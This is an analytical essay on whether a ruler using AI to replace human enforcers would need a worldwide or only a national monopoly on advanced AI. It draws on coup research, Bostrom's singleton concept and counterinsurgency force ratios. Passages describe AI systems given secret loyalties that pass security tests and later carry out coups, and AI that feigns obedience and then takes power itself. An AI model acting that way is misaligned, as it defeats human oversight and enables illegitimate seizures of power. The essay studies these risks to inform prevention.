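# Does one-person rule through AI require a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, or only a national one?

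## The question and the terms it turns on

One-person rule through AI is a hypothetical form of government in which one person controls a country using AI systems and machines, and so does not need the cooperation of anyone who could refuse. Every ruler so far, however brutal, has depended on soldiers, police and officials who followed orders. Some researchers think that advanced AI could end that dependence. If it does, the question is whether the ruler would need a monopoly on advanced AI worldwide or only within the country.

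Suppose an army of autonomous drones, a robot police force and a nationwide surveillance system all obey only one ruler, and a neighbouring state has AI that is at least as good. The people at home have nothing that could beat the ruler's machines, but the neighbour might. If the neighbour's AI is a real danger, the ruler needs a worldwide monopoly, meaning control of all AI anywhere that could threaten the ruler. If it is not, a national monopoly may be enough, meaning control of all the advanced AI that anyone can use inside the country, whatever AI other states have.

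Few authors have asked this question directly. Most of the relevant writing is about coups, arms races and the long-term future, so readers often have to infer an author's answer from an argument about something else. "Rule" and "monopoly" also have several meanings each, so two people who seem to disagree about the ruler's prospects may be using the words differently.

### Why rulers have needed other people

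Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators rely on others. They need personnel for the army, civil servants for the government and workers for the economy, so some power stays spread through society even under a dictatorship. These people can refuse to cooperate, as when troops won't fire on a crowd, and the paper describes this reluctance as one of the crucial checks on power throughout history.

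Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar point about present-day autocracies in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that their repression is limited by "the need to have humans carry out their orders", a line Magee quotes on The Health Care Blog. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei names four technologies that autocracies could use against their own citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, AI-powered mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice from AI.

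Automated enforcement means policing, surveillance and military force that AI systems and machines carry out instead of people. It would take away people's opportunities to refuse to cooperate with a ruler. Weapons that obey one person would replace soldiers who might not shoot, and AI administrators would replace officials who might resign. Strikes would lose their force once machines did the work. Loyal AI could even replace the allies who helped the ruler into power.

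One-person rule through AI depends on the AI being loyal to the ruler. Forethought researchers do not expect AI to be slavishly obedient to leaders by default, and they expect pressure to make it follow the law instead. They also consider AI that only pretends to obey. A coup that relied on such AI might succeed until the AI took power for itself. Whether a ruler needs a worldwide monopoly or just a national one matters only if the ruler has solved these problems.

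The loyalty argument explains only how a ruler could stop needing people at home. Foreign armies never took the ruler's orders, so replacing the ruler's own soldiers with machines does not by itself protect the ruler from one.

### Four aims that "rule" can mean

The least ambitious aim is to seize a country, which has sometimes taken very few people. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives some extreme cases: 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small forces won because the rest of the army stayed out, whether from fear of bloodshed, confusion or inertia. A seizure like that can be over before a foreign government has decided what to do, so better AI abroad would matter only if some state was ready to step in at once.

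Holding the country for the rest of the ruler's life, by contrast, takes decades. In that time other states can watch the regime, arm its opponents, cut off its supplies or build much better weapons. Success then depends on whether anyone abroad is both able and willing to act at some point, and whether the ruler's machines keep up with foreign weapons.

Some authors mean rule that lasts indefinitely. Human dictators die, but Hadshar suggests that a government run by AI systems could preserve a leader's values permanently. This is much harder than holding power for a few decades. If foreign states had a 1% chance each year of bringing the regime down, its chance of lasting *T* years would be 0.99 to the power *T*, which is about 74% for 30 years and about 5% for 300. The 1% is only an illustration, but with any constant risk above zero, the chance of survival falls towards zero over time.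 For a regime to have a real chance of lasting forever, the yearly risk must shrink so fast that the risks of all future years add up to a finite sum.

The obvious way to make one-person rule permanent is to have no rivals left. Hadshar writes that a regime faces no external threats if it is the only global hegemon. But 80,000 Hours also mentions in a footnote a way that leaves other powers in place. AI might let states make permanently binding commitments, and a state could then use threats to force others to recognize its regime forever. So even permanent rule does not strictly require rule over everyone, although this route is speculative.

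The last aim is to decide for the whole world. Davidson describes the research problem as whether a few people could use superhuman AI to seize power "over a country, or even the world", which makes world rule a further step beyond national rule. The Forethought report also treats the seizure of one state as the coup itself, and lists control of the rest of the world and indefinite rule as separate outcomes that might follow. Deciding for the world requires a worldwide monopoly almost by definition, since nobody can do it while other states can defy the decisions. Whether the other three aims require one is an open question, and the answer may differ for each.

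### Three things "monopoly" can mean

In the strict sense, a monopoly on AI means that nobody else has any, or at least none that is advanced. The United States had this kind of monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Writers on AI often use the word in a weaker sense, to mean having better AI than anyone else.

Leading in advanced AI is easily confused with being the only one to have it. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, moves from one to the other. According to its heading, whoever leads on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will have a decisive military advantage. A few lines later, Aschenbrenner writes that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". The heading covers a leader whose rival also has superintelligence but is two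 months behind. The later claim does not cover that case, which is the one that matters for a ruler with a capable neighbour.

A third meaning is having enough AI for the task, and how much is enough depends on the task. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that being much more powerful than an opponent often isn't enough to impose one's will. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and in Mateusz's account it failed in all three. Mateusz also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have met most attempts at contact with violence. The comparison is loose, as Mateusz partly concedes, because nobody stands to gain much by subduing the island. Still, it shows that the size of a technological gap doesn't determine how much control the stronger side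 gets.

Local dominance means having enough force and information to defeat any opposition inside a country, regardless of what other states have. How much AI this takes depends on what the ruler's opponents can get. According to the Forethought paper, if everyone had access to the most powerful systems, different actors could keep each other in check and a small group would still find it hard to take over. A national monopoly removes that check, but the ruler must also keep foreign AI out of the country, or at least out of the hands of the ruler's subjects. What other countries build can therefore matter at home even if they never attack.

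In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang distinguish two degrees of military advantage that AI might give a state over other states. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue adversaries, but nuclear deterrence would still hold. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance and control its rivals' fate. A strategic monopoly is a monopoly on power, and a state could have the best AI in the world, perhaps even the only advanced AI, without achieving it.

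### Bostrom's terms

Much of this debate uses vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Mateusz quotes Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other means large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". This standard is so high that a state that would win any war, but with terrible losses, might not meet it. The definition concerns what an actor *could* do, and Bostrom allows that a human organisation might have the advantage without using it. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) discusses the related argument that whatever dissuades humans from using the advantage would be less effective at restraining an AI.

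*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) presents a more specific version of the definition: having effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents. Read literally, this is a different property, because a ruler who can counter anything foreign states might try is safe from them but may still be unable to conquer any of them. That safety would be enough for someone who only wants to keep one country.

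Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can effectively control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, and so might a moral code that everybody accepted and enforced. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

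The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers hold advanced AI and none can dominate the rest. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), describes it as having "many independent centres of initiative". The article also distinguishes whether a singleton exists from whether a small group has captured the future, because a singleton could express the will of many people or of very few. Bostrom applies this distinction to the world as a whole, but it also applies to countries. A world of a hundred states, each ruled by one person with a robot army, would be multipolar even though only a hundred people ruled it.

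When a single state goes bad, Bostrom notes, others may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may seep in, and more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. One could call each of these an external check, meaning anything other states do, or are able to do, that limits or ends a ruler's power at home. A bad singleton faces none of these checks, because no states exist outside it. Bostrom had ordinary states in mind, and some of the checks may work less well on a ruler who no longer needs the population. Emigration, for instance, hurts a government that needs workers.

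Dominance abroad does not guarantee control at home. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out that a state that "wins" an AI race might fail to remain stable internally. A country could in principle hold a decisive strategic advantage while its factions fought over who commanded it.

### Where the definition decides the answer

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The 80,000 Hours profile defines extreme power concentration as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. Hadshar observes that no institution makes all those decisions today, not even the world's most powerful government. An AI-enabled takeover of one government therefore doesn't meet the definition, and those who seized it might still be far from meeting it. Anyone who starts from this definition will conclude, without any evidence about drones or foreign armies,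 that national control isn't enough.

The Forethought report sets the threshold lower. It calls the seizure of a sovereign state deeply concerning "in its own right" and says that it would already constitute "extreme concentration of power", which is nearly the same phrase as in the other text. Hadshar worked on both, and nothing suggests a change of mind. The Forethought report is about who might overthrow a government, while the other text is about who will decide the future of humanity.

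The scenarios in the two texts differ accordingly. In the Forethought report, the fictional head of a US government AI project has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. The story ends there, without describing how other countries respond. The 80,000 Hours scenario continues until the US economy has tripled, other nations have stagnated, and the executives of two AI companies could dictate terms to other countries if they wanted to.

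Even with the definitions settled, there is a factual dispute about what would happen to a ruler whose neighbour has comparable AI. There are three main views. The first is that dominance within one country is enough, because it lets the ruler govern there without the cooperation of anyone who could refuse, however good other states' AI is. The second is that AI would secure the ruler's power only at home, and that rival states with comparable AI would limit the ruler or bring the ruler down. The third is that rule over the country that leads in AI would turn into rule over the world, so a national monopoly there would be a stage on the way to a worldwide one.

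## The view that controlling one country is enough

Rulers lose power at home mainly when the people who enforce their orders stop obeying, or when so many others rise up that the enforcers can't stop them. The two often happen together, as when soldiers facing a huge crowd change sides. Machines that obeyed only the ruler would not change sides, so the ruler would only have to fear an uprising strong enough to defeat the machines. Automated surveillance would also make such an uprising harder to organise.

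Both dangers depend on the balance of force inside the country. Protesters facing the ruler's drones get no help from better drones in a laboratory on another continent. Foreign AI matters only if somebody uses it against the ruler, by invading, arming the opposition or breaking into the ruler's systems. If nobody does, one-person rule would require only that the ruler's AI be better than whatever the opposition at home can get, even if it is mediocre by world standards.

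No single author sets the argument out this way. It is a reconstruction, mainly from the Forethought research on coups.

### Replacing soldiers' loyalty with machines

On episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Tom Davidson explained in August 2025 how military coups work, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Hardly any soldiers want to fight their own army, so most try to end up on the winning side. The plotters need to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. They might capture a radio station and announce that the generals are with them, or call the senior officers together, declare that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can win this way if the rest can't tell what their colleagues think. The attempt would fail if two-thirds of the army knew that they all backed the old government.

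A ruler who gains power this way can lose it the same way, because soldiers who obey only while they expect others to obey will stop when that expectation changes. Machines that simply follow one person's orders don't have this weakness. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that the secret loyalty of 10% of military AI systems would be enough for a plotter if the other 90% defaulted to doing nothing in a chaotic constitutional crisis.

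The Forethought researchers likewise argue that the danger can be serious even if a military isn't fully automated, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups. One of their examples is Gabon, where 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba in the 1960s with little domestic resistance. This example fits poorly with the view that controlling one country is enough, because French troops put M'ba back in office within days.

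Holding power also requires more than taking it. A hundred and fifty soldiers can occupy a palace but can't police a country, and even an army that can do both may be unable to run the country without the cooperation of the rest of society. On AXRP, Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so many parts of society were unhappy with how the country was run. He suggested that sufficiently powerful AI might replace the people who refuse to cooperate.

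That would take much more than drones. AI and robots would have to do enough ordinary work to keep the country supplied with food, electricity and everything else the ruler wanted. This is a high bar, but the ruler's AI could meet it without being better than the neighbouring countries' AI.

### What the Forethought researchers claim about seizing one state

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought describe three ways AI could raise the risk of a coup. Leaders could openly replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them. A developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup on command. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

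How much of a lead in AI the plotter needs depends on how they use it to take power. Exclusive access to advanced AI is by definition a lead, but only over the people who might resist, most of whom live in the same country. An AI's open loyalty to the plotter requires no lead, while a secret loyalty is easier to hide when the developer's technology is well ahead of the inspectors'.

Davidson described on AXRP how open loyalty might lead to a coup in the United States. During a period of tension with China, the president insists that military AI must obey the commander-in-chief, just as drones have always obeyed their operators, and overrides those who warn that this would make a coup possible. The president can then increasingly ignore checks and balances, and can send drones to break up protests when human soldiers would have refused. Davidson thought this could work without a brilliant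 AI strategist because the strategy is obvious. Davidson was much less sure that exclusive access to advanced AI would be enough without loyal machines throughout the state. In Davidson's view, the most obvious use of that access would be to work out how to get loyal machines into place. Otherwise, the plotter would need something closer to science fiction, such as hidden factories that quickly produce extraordinary weapons.

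This ranking supports the view that one country is enough. The route Davidson finds clearest depends on authority over a country's own weapons, and a president can have that authority even if another state has better AI.

The Forethought researchers also write that their analysis does not depend on strong assumptions about how many leading AI projects there are. They think the risk is "significantly higher" if there is only one, but still serious if several companies have similar capabilities. A single project is riskier partly because it could end up supplying the AI behind every new weapon while being the only organisation with the expertise to check it. With several projects, each can inspect the others' work, and a government can buy from more than one.

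Applying this to foreign states requires an inference, because the researchers were mainly thinking of projects under the same government, and a rival company is different from a rival country. Still, competitors at home can inspect the plotter's systems and warn the government. If someone can seize power despite them, competitors abroad seem even less likely to prevent it. The inference is weaker for the years after the coup, because a foreign government has an army and a company usually does not.

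The researchers seem to think AI abroad has some relevance, because their many proposed measures against coups include spreading decisions about AI across countries. This could be done through formal agreements or by supporting advanced AI development and the supply of computing hardware in more than one country. A formal agreement could help even before a coup, by giving foreign partners a say in how an AI project operates. The researchers do not explain how a foreign project would stop a president who had already deployed robots in the streets.

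A more general argument, which doesn't involve coups, is that people would lose bargaining power if machines could do their work, whether one state had a clear lead in AI or ten were equally advanced. A runaway lead would give its holder additional power, but automation alone would shift power towards whoever controls the machines. A state with capable rivals may also automate its army sooner, for fear of falling behind.

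### How many enforcers a country needs

Military planners have rough figures for the force needed to control a population. The best known come from *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan 1995), an article about interventions to restore order in failing states. Quinlivan, who worked at the research organisation RAND, argued that the size of the force should depend on the number of inhabitants rather than the number of guerrillas. Most of the personnel in such a campaign guard, watch and control ordinary people, and relatively few hunt guerrillas.

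Quinlivan divided the combined number of soldiers and police by the population. The right-hand column below shows the same ratios applied to an imaginary country of 50 million people.

| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | Equivalent force for 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policing in the United States, early 1990s | 2.3 | 115,000 |
| Campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | 285,000 |
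| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 330,000 |
| British campaign in Malaya, 1952 | about 20 | 1,000,000 |
| Northern Ireland, for over 25 years | about 20 | 1,000,000 |

Later planners adopted the figure of 20 per 1,000 people as a rule of thumb. By that rule, a ruler of 50 million people needs about a million enforcers, or machines that can do the same work.

The number of machines could be smaller. An average American employee works about 1,800 of the year's 8,760 hours, so a machine that never rested could do the work hours of nearly five people, and about 205,000 machines could match a million enforcers. The Forethought researchers cite a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 with mass production. A million enforcers work 1.8 billion hours a year, which would cost about $32 billion at $18 an hour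 and less than $2 billion at $1. These figures leave out charging and repairs, and they assume robots that can do everything a police officer does, which would take significant technical progress, but a network of cameras might make many patrols unnecessary.

None of these calculations depends on how capable the world's best AI is. If a foreign laboratory made its models twice as capable, the ruler would still need the equivalent of a million enforcers.

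The figure of a million is much less certain than it looks. Quinlivan described the link between population and force size as "illustrated rather than proven" by the historical cases. The ratios record how many people governments deployed, whether or not they succeeded. Quinlivan considered a large force necessary for success but not sufficient. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) adds that the conclusions rested on just 13 cases, and that other studies from the period had similarly small samples.

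Larger samples have produced different answers. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US Defense Department, examined 41 counterinsurgency campaigns and concluded that counterinsurgents may need 40 to 50 troops per 1,000 inhabitants to have reasonably high confidence of success. The imaginary country would then need 2 to 2.5 million troops. The Dupuy Institute analysed 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations since the Second World War and found that outcomes closely tracked the number of troops per insurgent. Governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won. By that measure, a ruler with a million enforcers could be confident of beating 100,000 active rebels, or 0.2% of the population. If 1% of the population took up arms, the ruler would want 5 million enforcers.

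According to *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies*, the number of troops needed also depends on the strategy and on whether the campaign is at home or abroad. Protecting and coercing a whole population takes more troops than concentrating on the enemy. A ruthless ruler might manage with fewer people than the British had in Malaya, but a brutal campaign can still require a large force. Quinlivan noted that the campaign in Punjab, where human rights groups alleged hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, took about 115,000 security personnel for some 20 million inhabitants.

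The estimates range from a few hundred thousand enforcers to several million, and the researchers disagree even about what to count. The measures they use (the number of inhabitants, the number of rebels and the ruler's strategy) all describe the country itself, which supports the view that foreign AI doesn't matter so long as it stays abroad. But if a neighbour armed 100,000 rebels with drones, they could be as dangerous as a much larger group, and the old ratios would no longer be a useful guide.

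### Foreign models in the hands of opponents

When people warn that someone could use powerful AI to do harm, Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, thinks it's natural to ask why others wouldn't use powerful AI to stop them. Under one-person rule, citizens might do this with foreign open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed ones. Even a very large model fits on a portable hard drive, and border police can't find every drive. Once a model is inside the country, people can copy it and share it with others.

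The opposition could use a model published in another country to plan protests, write propaganda, design weapons and look for flaws in the software of the ruler's drones. The ruler might then have no real national monopoly. To keep one, the ruler would have to stop other countries from publishing models, which begins to resemble a worldwide monopoly.

But a model is of limited use without the computing power to run many copies of it. The Forethought researchers estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of an AI system as efficient as the human brain, whereas a dissident with a hidden computer might run a few. They also warn that a small group could still have exclusive capabilities after sharing a model, if it kept most of the computing power needed to get the best results. Suppose the ruler's data centres ran 10 million copies and the opposition ran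 10,000 on hidden machines. The ruler would have a thousand times as many AI analysts, planners and hackers. Open-weight models can make the opposition's copies as skilled as the ruler's, but no more skilled, because the ruler can download the same models.

The opposition would also need machines and privacy. A model can design a drone, but someone has to buy the motors, batteries and explosives and secretly assemble thousands of drones. The ruler can track chip sales, look for unusual electricity use and read people's messages. Recruiting makes a resistance group stronger, but each new member also gives the ruler another chance to find it through surveillance.

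This is a good reply if the danger is an armed uprising by ordinary citizens against an established ruler, but it is weaker against sabotage, since attacking software takes far less equipment than fighting a battle. The Forethought researchers point out that if one project's AI designs most military systems in a hurry, they may share flaws, and a few of these might be enough to compromise most of the systems. They were worried about people hacking a democratic country's robots to stage a coup, but a dictator's robots could have the same problem. Their scenario assumes an attacker with much stronger cyber capabilities than anyone else, which a dissident with a downloaded model wouldn't have, and the ruler could use millions of AI copies to find the flaws first. Even so, the opposition needs only one serious flaw that the ruler has missed, as long as it works on enough machines at once.

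The reply also depends on opponents having little equipment of their own. Just after a takeover, companies, universities and regional governments may still own data centres and large numbers of robots. The Forethought researchers argue that, to prevent coups, governments should consider what a factory could produce as well as its intended use, because a plant for general-purpose drones might quickly switch to military ones. A new ruler would have the same worry, since in a highly automated economy any group that controlled a fleet of warehouse robots could have the beginnings of an army. The ruler would therefore need control of most civilian machines as well as military ones. Until then, a good foreign model could be very useful to the opposition.

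Dissidents could also get around the shortage of computing power by using models that a foreign government or company runs in its own data centres. They would need only an internet connection, and they could use the best AI in the world instead of the best published model. The ruler could cut the country off from foreign networks, though this would hurt trade somewhat, but would still have to find satellite terminals and other hidden links. The dissidents would still lack robots and have to hide, so remote access alone might not bring the ruler down. The view that one country is enough already makes an exception for foreign AI used against the ruler, and this includes remote access. However, remote access is a much cheaper and safer way for another state to intervene than an invasion.

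In practice, a national monopoly would depend more on controlling the chips, robots and networks inside the country than on keeping out every model file. That is hard for a police state to do, but it doesn't require controlling what other countries build.

### Lasting power and foreign armies

Ruling one country might give someone power well beyond its borders. An 80,000 Hours article on totalitarian regimes that could last for millennia argues that a totalitarian ruler entrenched in one of today's great powers might control a significant fraction of humanity's future "in expectation", meaning that each outcome is weighted by its probability. By this measure, permanent control of a country with a fifth of the world's power counts as much as a one-in-five chance of permanently controlling everything. Such a ruler could oppress many people indefinitely and influence decisions that affect everyone,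 such as how to govern space. Given how common authoritarian government is, 80,000 Hours thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

The argument works only if the ruler, or someone with the same aims, stays in power. Totalitarian states have typically fallen because of war, internal resistance or failed successions. Loyal machines would help the ruler against resistance, and an AI successor, with error correction to keep its goals from changing, might solve succession, but neither would stop an invasion. 80,000 Hours estimates that, if the technology makes permanent totalitarian rule possible, a dictator who tried to establish it would have around a 5% chance of success. It says the figure is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist.

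Even without a foreign attack, AI progress abroad can weaken a ruler's control at home, although this may take years. The opposition will be able to download or smuggle in better AI systems in ten years than it can now, so a ruler who stopped improving their own could eventually face opponents with better ones. Most countries would have to buy the advanced chips for those improvements from a few foreign suppliers.

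A stronger state that decides to attack is a more immediate danger. Nazi Germany lasted only 12 years, and foreign armies ended it. Machines that obeyed Hitler alone would have protected him from the German officers who tried to overthrow the regime in July 1944, but the Allied armies would still have been advancing toward Berlin.

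## The view that rival states would bring such a ruler down

The defeat of Nazi Germany is one of the main cases in an older argument that ruling one country isn't enough to stay in power. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked why the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century were so short-lived, and whether a future one could last much longer. He concluded that it could, but that its chances would be far better if no freer countries existed alongside it.

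Caplan was writing about totalitarian regimes, which try to remake their people through terror, an all-embracing ideology and control of the economy. Someone who ruled alone through AI might not have that aim. The chapter also predates modern AI and hardly mentions AI at all, so it takes some inference to apply it to a ruler with AI systems that obey them.

### The totalitarian dilemma

In Caplan's account, the main totalitarian regimes ended either by losing a war, as the Nazis did, or by softening under new leaders, as the Soviet Union and China did after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks the new leaders changed course because they didn't want to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He rejects the common explanation that their systems had proved unworkable, because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and the reforms came when conditions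 were comparatively good.

Caplan thinks their change of heart was probably due mainly to the existence of freer countries, where people were obviously richer and happier. The regimes limited contact with foreigners, but the news leaked in. Senior party members often saw the outside world for themselves, so some of the people who lost faith in the system were candidates to run it.

Caplan describes a "totalitarian dilemma". A regime that stays open to the world gets unreliable successors, because its future leaders are exposed to foreign influence. It can prevent this by shutting out the world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow ideas from abroad and its progress becomes very slow. If its neighbours keep growing, they may one day be able to remove it at little risk to themselves.

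A totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma. Its officials would have no evidence that a better way of life was possible, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan therefore considers world government the most dangerous political development. In a preview of the chapter on the blog Econlib (2005), he also warned of a technological danger, namely anything that helps solve the problem of succession.

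Caplan also describes a way for such regimes to last without a world government. His example is George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which three totalitarian states divide the world. Each has to keep up only with two other stagnant societies, and none makes the others look bad by comparison. By this reasoning, a ruler could do without a worldwide monopoly on AI if every other state were just as repressive. The arrangement would be fragile, because a single country that liberalised could destabilise the others.

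Caplan notes a further exception in a footnote. Ordinary authoritarian governments face only a weak form of the dilemma, because many of them give their citizens a reasonably good life. They can let people travel and trade without much fear of what those people will see. A ruler whose robots kept the population comfortable might likewise have less to fear from foreign comparisons than Stalin's successors did.

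Ilya Somin, a law professor, has made a simpler version of the argument, first on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy and later at greater length for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He writes that rival, relatively free societies have historically been the greatest threat to totalitarian regimes. Such societies may overthrow a regime by force, as in Germany, or set an example that makes its subjects restive and encourages reforms that bring it down, as in the Soviet bloc. A global regime would face neither risk, and its subjects would have nowhere to emigrate.

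Somin thinks a world government is highly unlikely to start out totalitarian. He worries that a democratic one might decay, and gives the example of a world government with a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. He puts the risk over a century at 37%, but that is about the chance that the democracy survives (0.99 to the power 100). The risk of dictatorship is about 63%, which makes his point stronger.

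Between them, Caplan and Somin describe four ways other states can end or change a regime. They can conquer it, outgrow it, show its people a better life, or influence whoever takes over when the ruler dies. All four worked on regimes that depended on human labour and obedience, and automation would affect some of these methods more than others.

### Conquest

Caplan argues that only crushing military defeat forced the Nazis from power, because Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator. The July 1944 plot is a partial exception, but it failed, and Germany was already losing the war.

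Automation leaves this danger in place, because whether the ruler's machines can beat an invader's depends on how good the other state's AI is.

History suggests that a cautious ruler has less to fear from rival states. In 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare (2024) lists four regimes that fell to military defeat: Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, Imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. All four had attacked other countries. Stalin and Mao, whom Caplan describes as far less expansionist than Hitler, died in office. Caplan thinks Hitler could also have remained dictator for life with a less aggressive foreign policy, which his own generals favoured. These are only a few cases, and Stalin and Mao ruled countries that were very hard to invade, so they are weak evidence that a cautious ruler of a small country would be safe.

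Dictators are also prone to blunders that start or lose wars. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler declared war on the United States. Caplan blames the concentration of power, which lets one person's quirks decide the fate of millions, and subordinates' fear that the leader may treat bad news as disloyalty. One-person rule through AI would concentrate power even further. AI advisers would have no reason to fear the secret police and might give the ruler franker advice than any general would. But the ruler could also ignore them or train them to flatter him.

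### Falling behind

The Soviet Union spent its last decades trying to keep up with richer rivals and failed, but nobody invaded. Caplan doesn't think poor performance was enough to bring the system down. The leadership appointed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and he lost control of his moderate reforms. The Eastern European satellite states broke away in 1989, and the union collapsed in 1991. Caplan argues that the leaders could have avoided this by considering only hard-liners for the job.

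If he is right, economic decline endangers a regime mainly indirectly, by giving leaders a reason to reform and by weakening the country relative to its neighbours. A sufficiently ruthless leader can resist reform, but ruthlessness doesn't help with the country's relative weakness.

Closed countries fall behind partly because progress depends on people exchanging ideas, and people can use the same contacts to learn about life elsewhere and organise. Caplan mentions that some of Orwell's critics think technologies such as photocopiers and fax machines undermined the regimes behind the Iron Curtain in this way.

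AI might remove much of this trade-off, a possibility Caplan didn't consider. If AI systems did the research, the ruler could cut the population off from the world while the systems read everything foreign scientists published. The country would get many of the benefits of openness without exposing future leaders to foreign ideas. The ruler would gain less from this if foreign laboratories kept their best work secret, or if the country depended on other states for chips.

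Falling behind rival economies could also become dangerous much sooner. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and one grows at 3% a year while the other grows at 1%. The faster-growing economy would be twice as large as the other after about 35 years. If AI raised both growth rates tenfold, to 30% and 10%, that would take about four years. A ruler who neglected the economy might then face the consequences within a few years, whereas a twentieth-century dictator could neglect it for decades and leave them to a successor.

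80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which a totalitarian government entrenches itself in one large country with technology that it has re-invented, bought, copied or stolen from elsewhere. But the government would have to keep catching up for as long as it had rivals, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a leader in AI could create barriers to competition so large that latecomers would find it practically impossible to catch up.

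*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. The technology moves easily across borders, and the race for scientific and economic leadership ties these states to the booms and busts of the world economy. If AI delivers the gains people hope for, it will also leave these states with more redundant and disaffected citizens. Officials also can't frighten an AI into obedience as they can a person.

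Some of these problems would be less serious for a ruler with fully loyal machines. Such a ruler wouldn't need to frighten the machines, and angry citizens would be dangerous only if they could defeat them or get help from abroad. Dependence on the world economy is harder to escape, because a country that needs no human workers may still need foreign chips, fuel or minerals. Other states could use that dependence to pressure the ruler without going to war.

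North Korea is an obvious objection to this view. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, passing power from father to son twice, while neighboring South Korea has become vastly richer. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, but even that exposure to the outside world didn't make him a reformer. The usual reply is that North Korea has foreign support and can deter an attack. China and Russia have supported it, and David Althaus, in a comment on the 80,000 Hours article, sees it as part of a loose alliance of autocracies. It also has nuclear weapons, and artillery within range of Seoul, so nobody could remove the regime with as little risk as Caplan had in mind. This explains why North Korea has survived, but it also shows that a backward dictatorship can survive with the right allies and weapons. A ruler with mediocre AI might obtain both, though the weapons would have to keep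 deterring rivals as their technology improved.

### The example of a better life abroad

On 9 November 1989, East German border guards in Berlin faced a growing crowd that wanted to cross to the West and, without clear orders, opened the gates. Somin argues that the example of the West played an important role in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, and that the new democracies in Spain and Portugal probably helped inspire those in Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s.

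A foreign example changes what people want, but it threatens a ruler only if the ruler needs those people or can't control them. The crowd at the Berlin Wall in 1989 succeeded because the guards opened the gates. Machines with standing orders to keep the gates shut would have followed them, however attractive West Berlin looked.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue, depend on their citizens less than other states do and can act more independently of them. A ruler with an automated economy would be in a similar position, but could also do without human guards and oil workers.

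Caplan thought the outside world did the most damage when it disillusioned the party elite. Under complete one-person rule, no elite's loyalty would matter, and a foreign example could usefully persuade only the ruler. This check therefore seems likely to weaken more than any other as automation advances. It would still have some force in the meantime. As long as a few hundred engineers maintained the robots, for example, the ruler would have to care what they thought, and such people tend to follow foreign research and have colleagues abroad.

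### Succession

After Mao died in 1976 and a brief power struggle followed, the pragmatic Deng Xiaoping took over. He reduced the role of ideology in daily life, in effect privatised farming and moved the country towards a market economy. China remained a dictatorship, but Caplan considers it authoritarian rather than totalitarian from then on. The Soviet Union had changed in a similar way under Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, who released most of the slave labourers and killed far fewer people than Stalin had.

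No foreign government put Deng or Khrushchev in power. In Caplan's account, other countries mattered because their success made it harder to keep believing in the old policies. Caplan writes that Mao could have made continuity more likely by killing every suspected reformer, including Deng.

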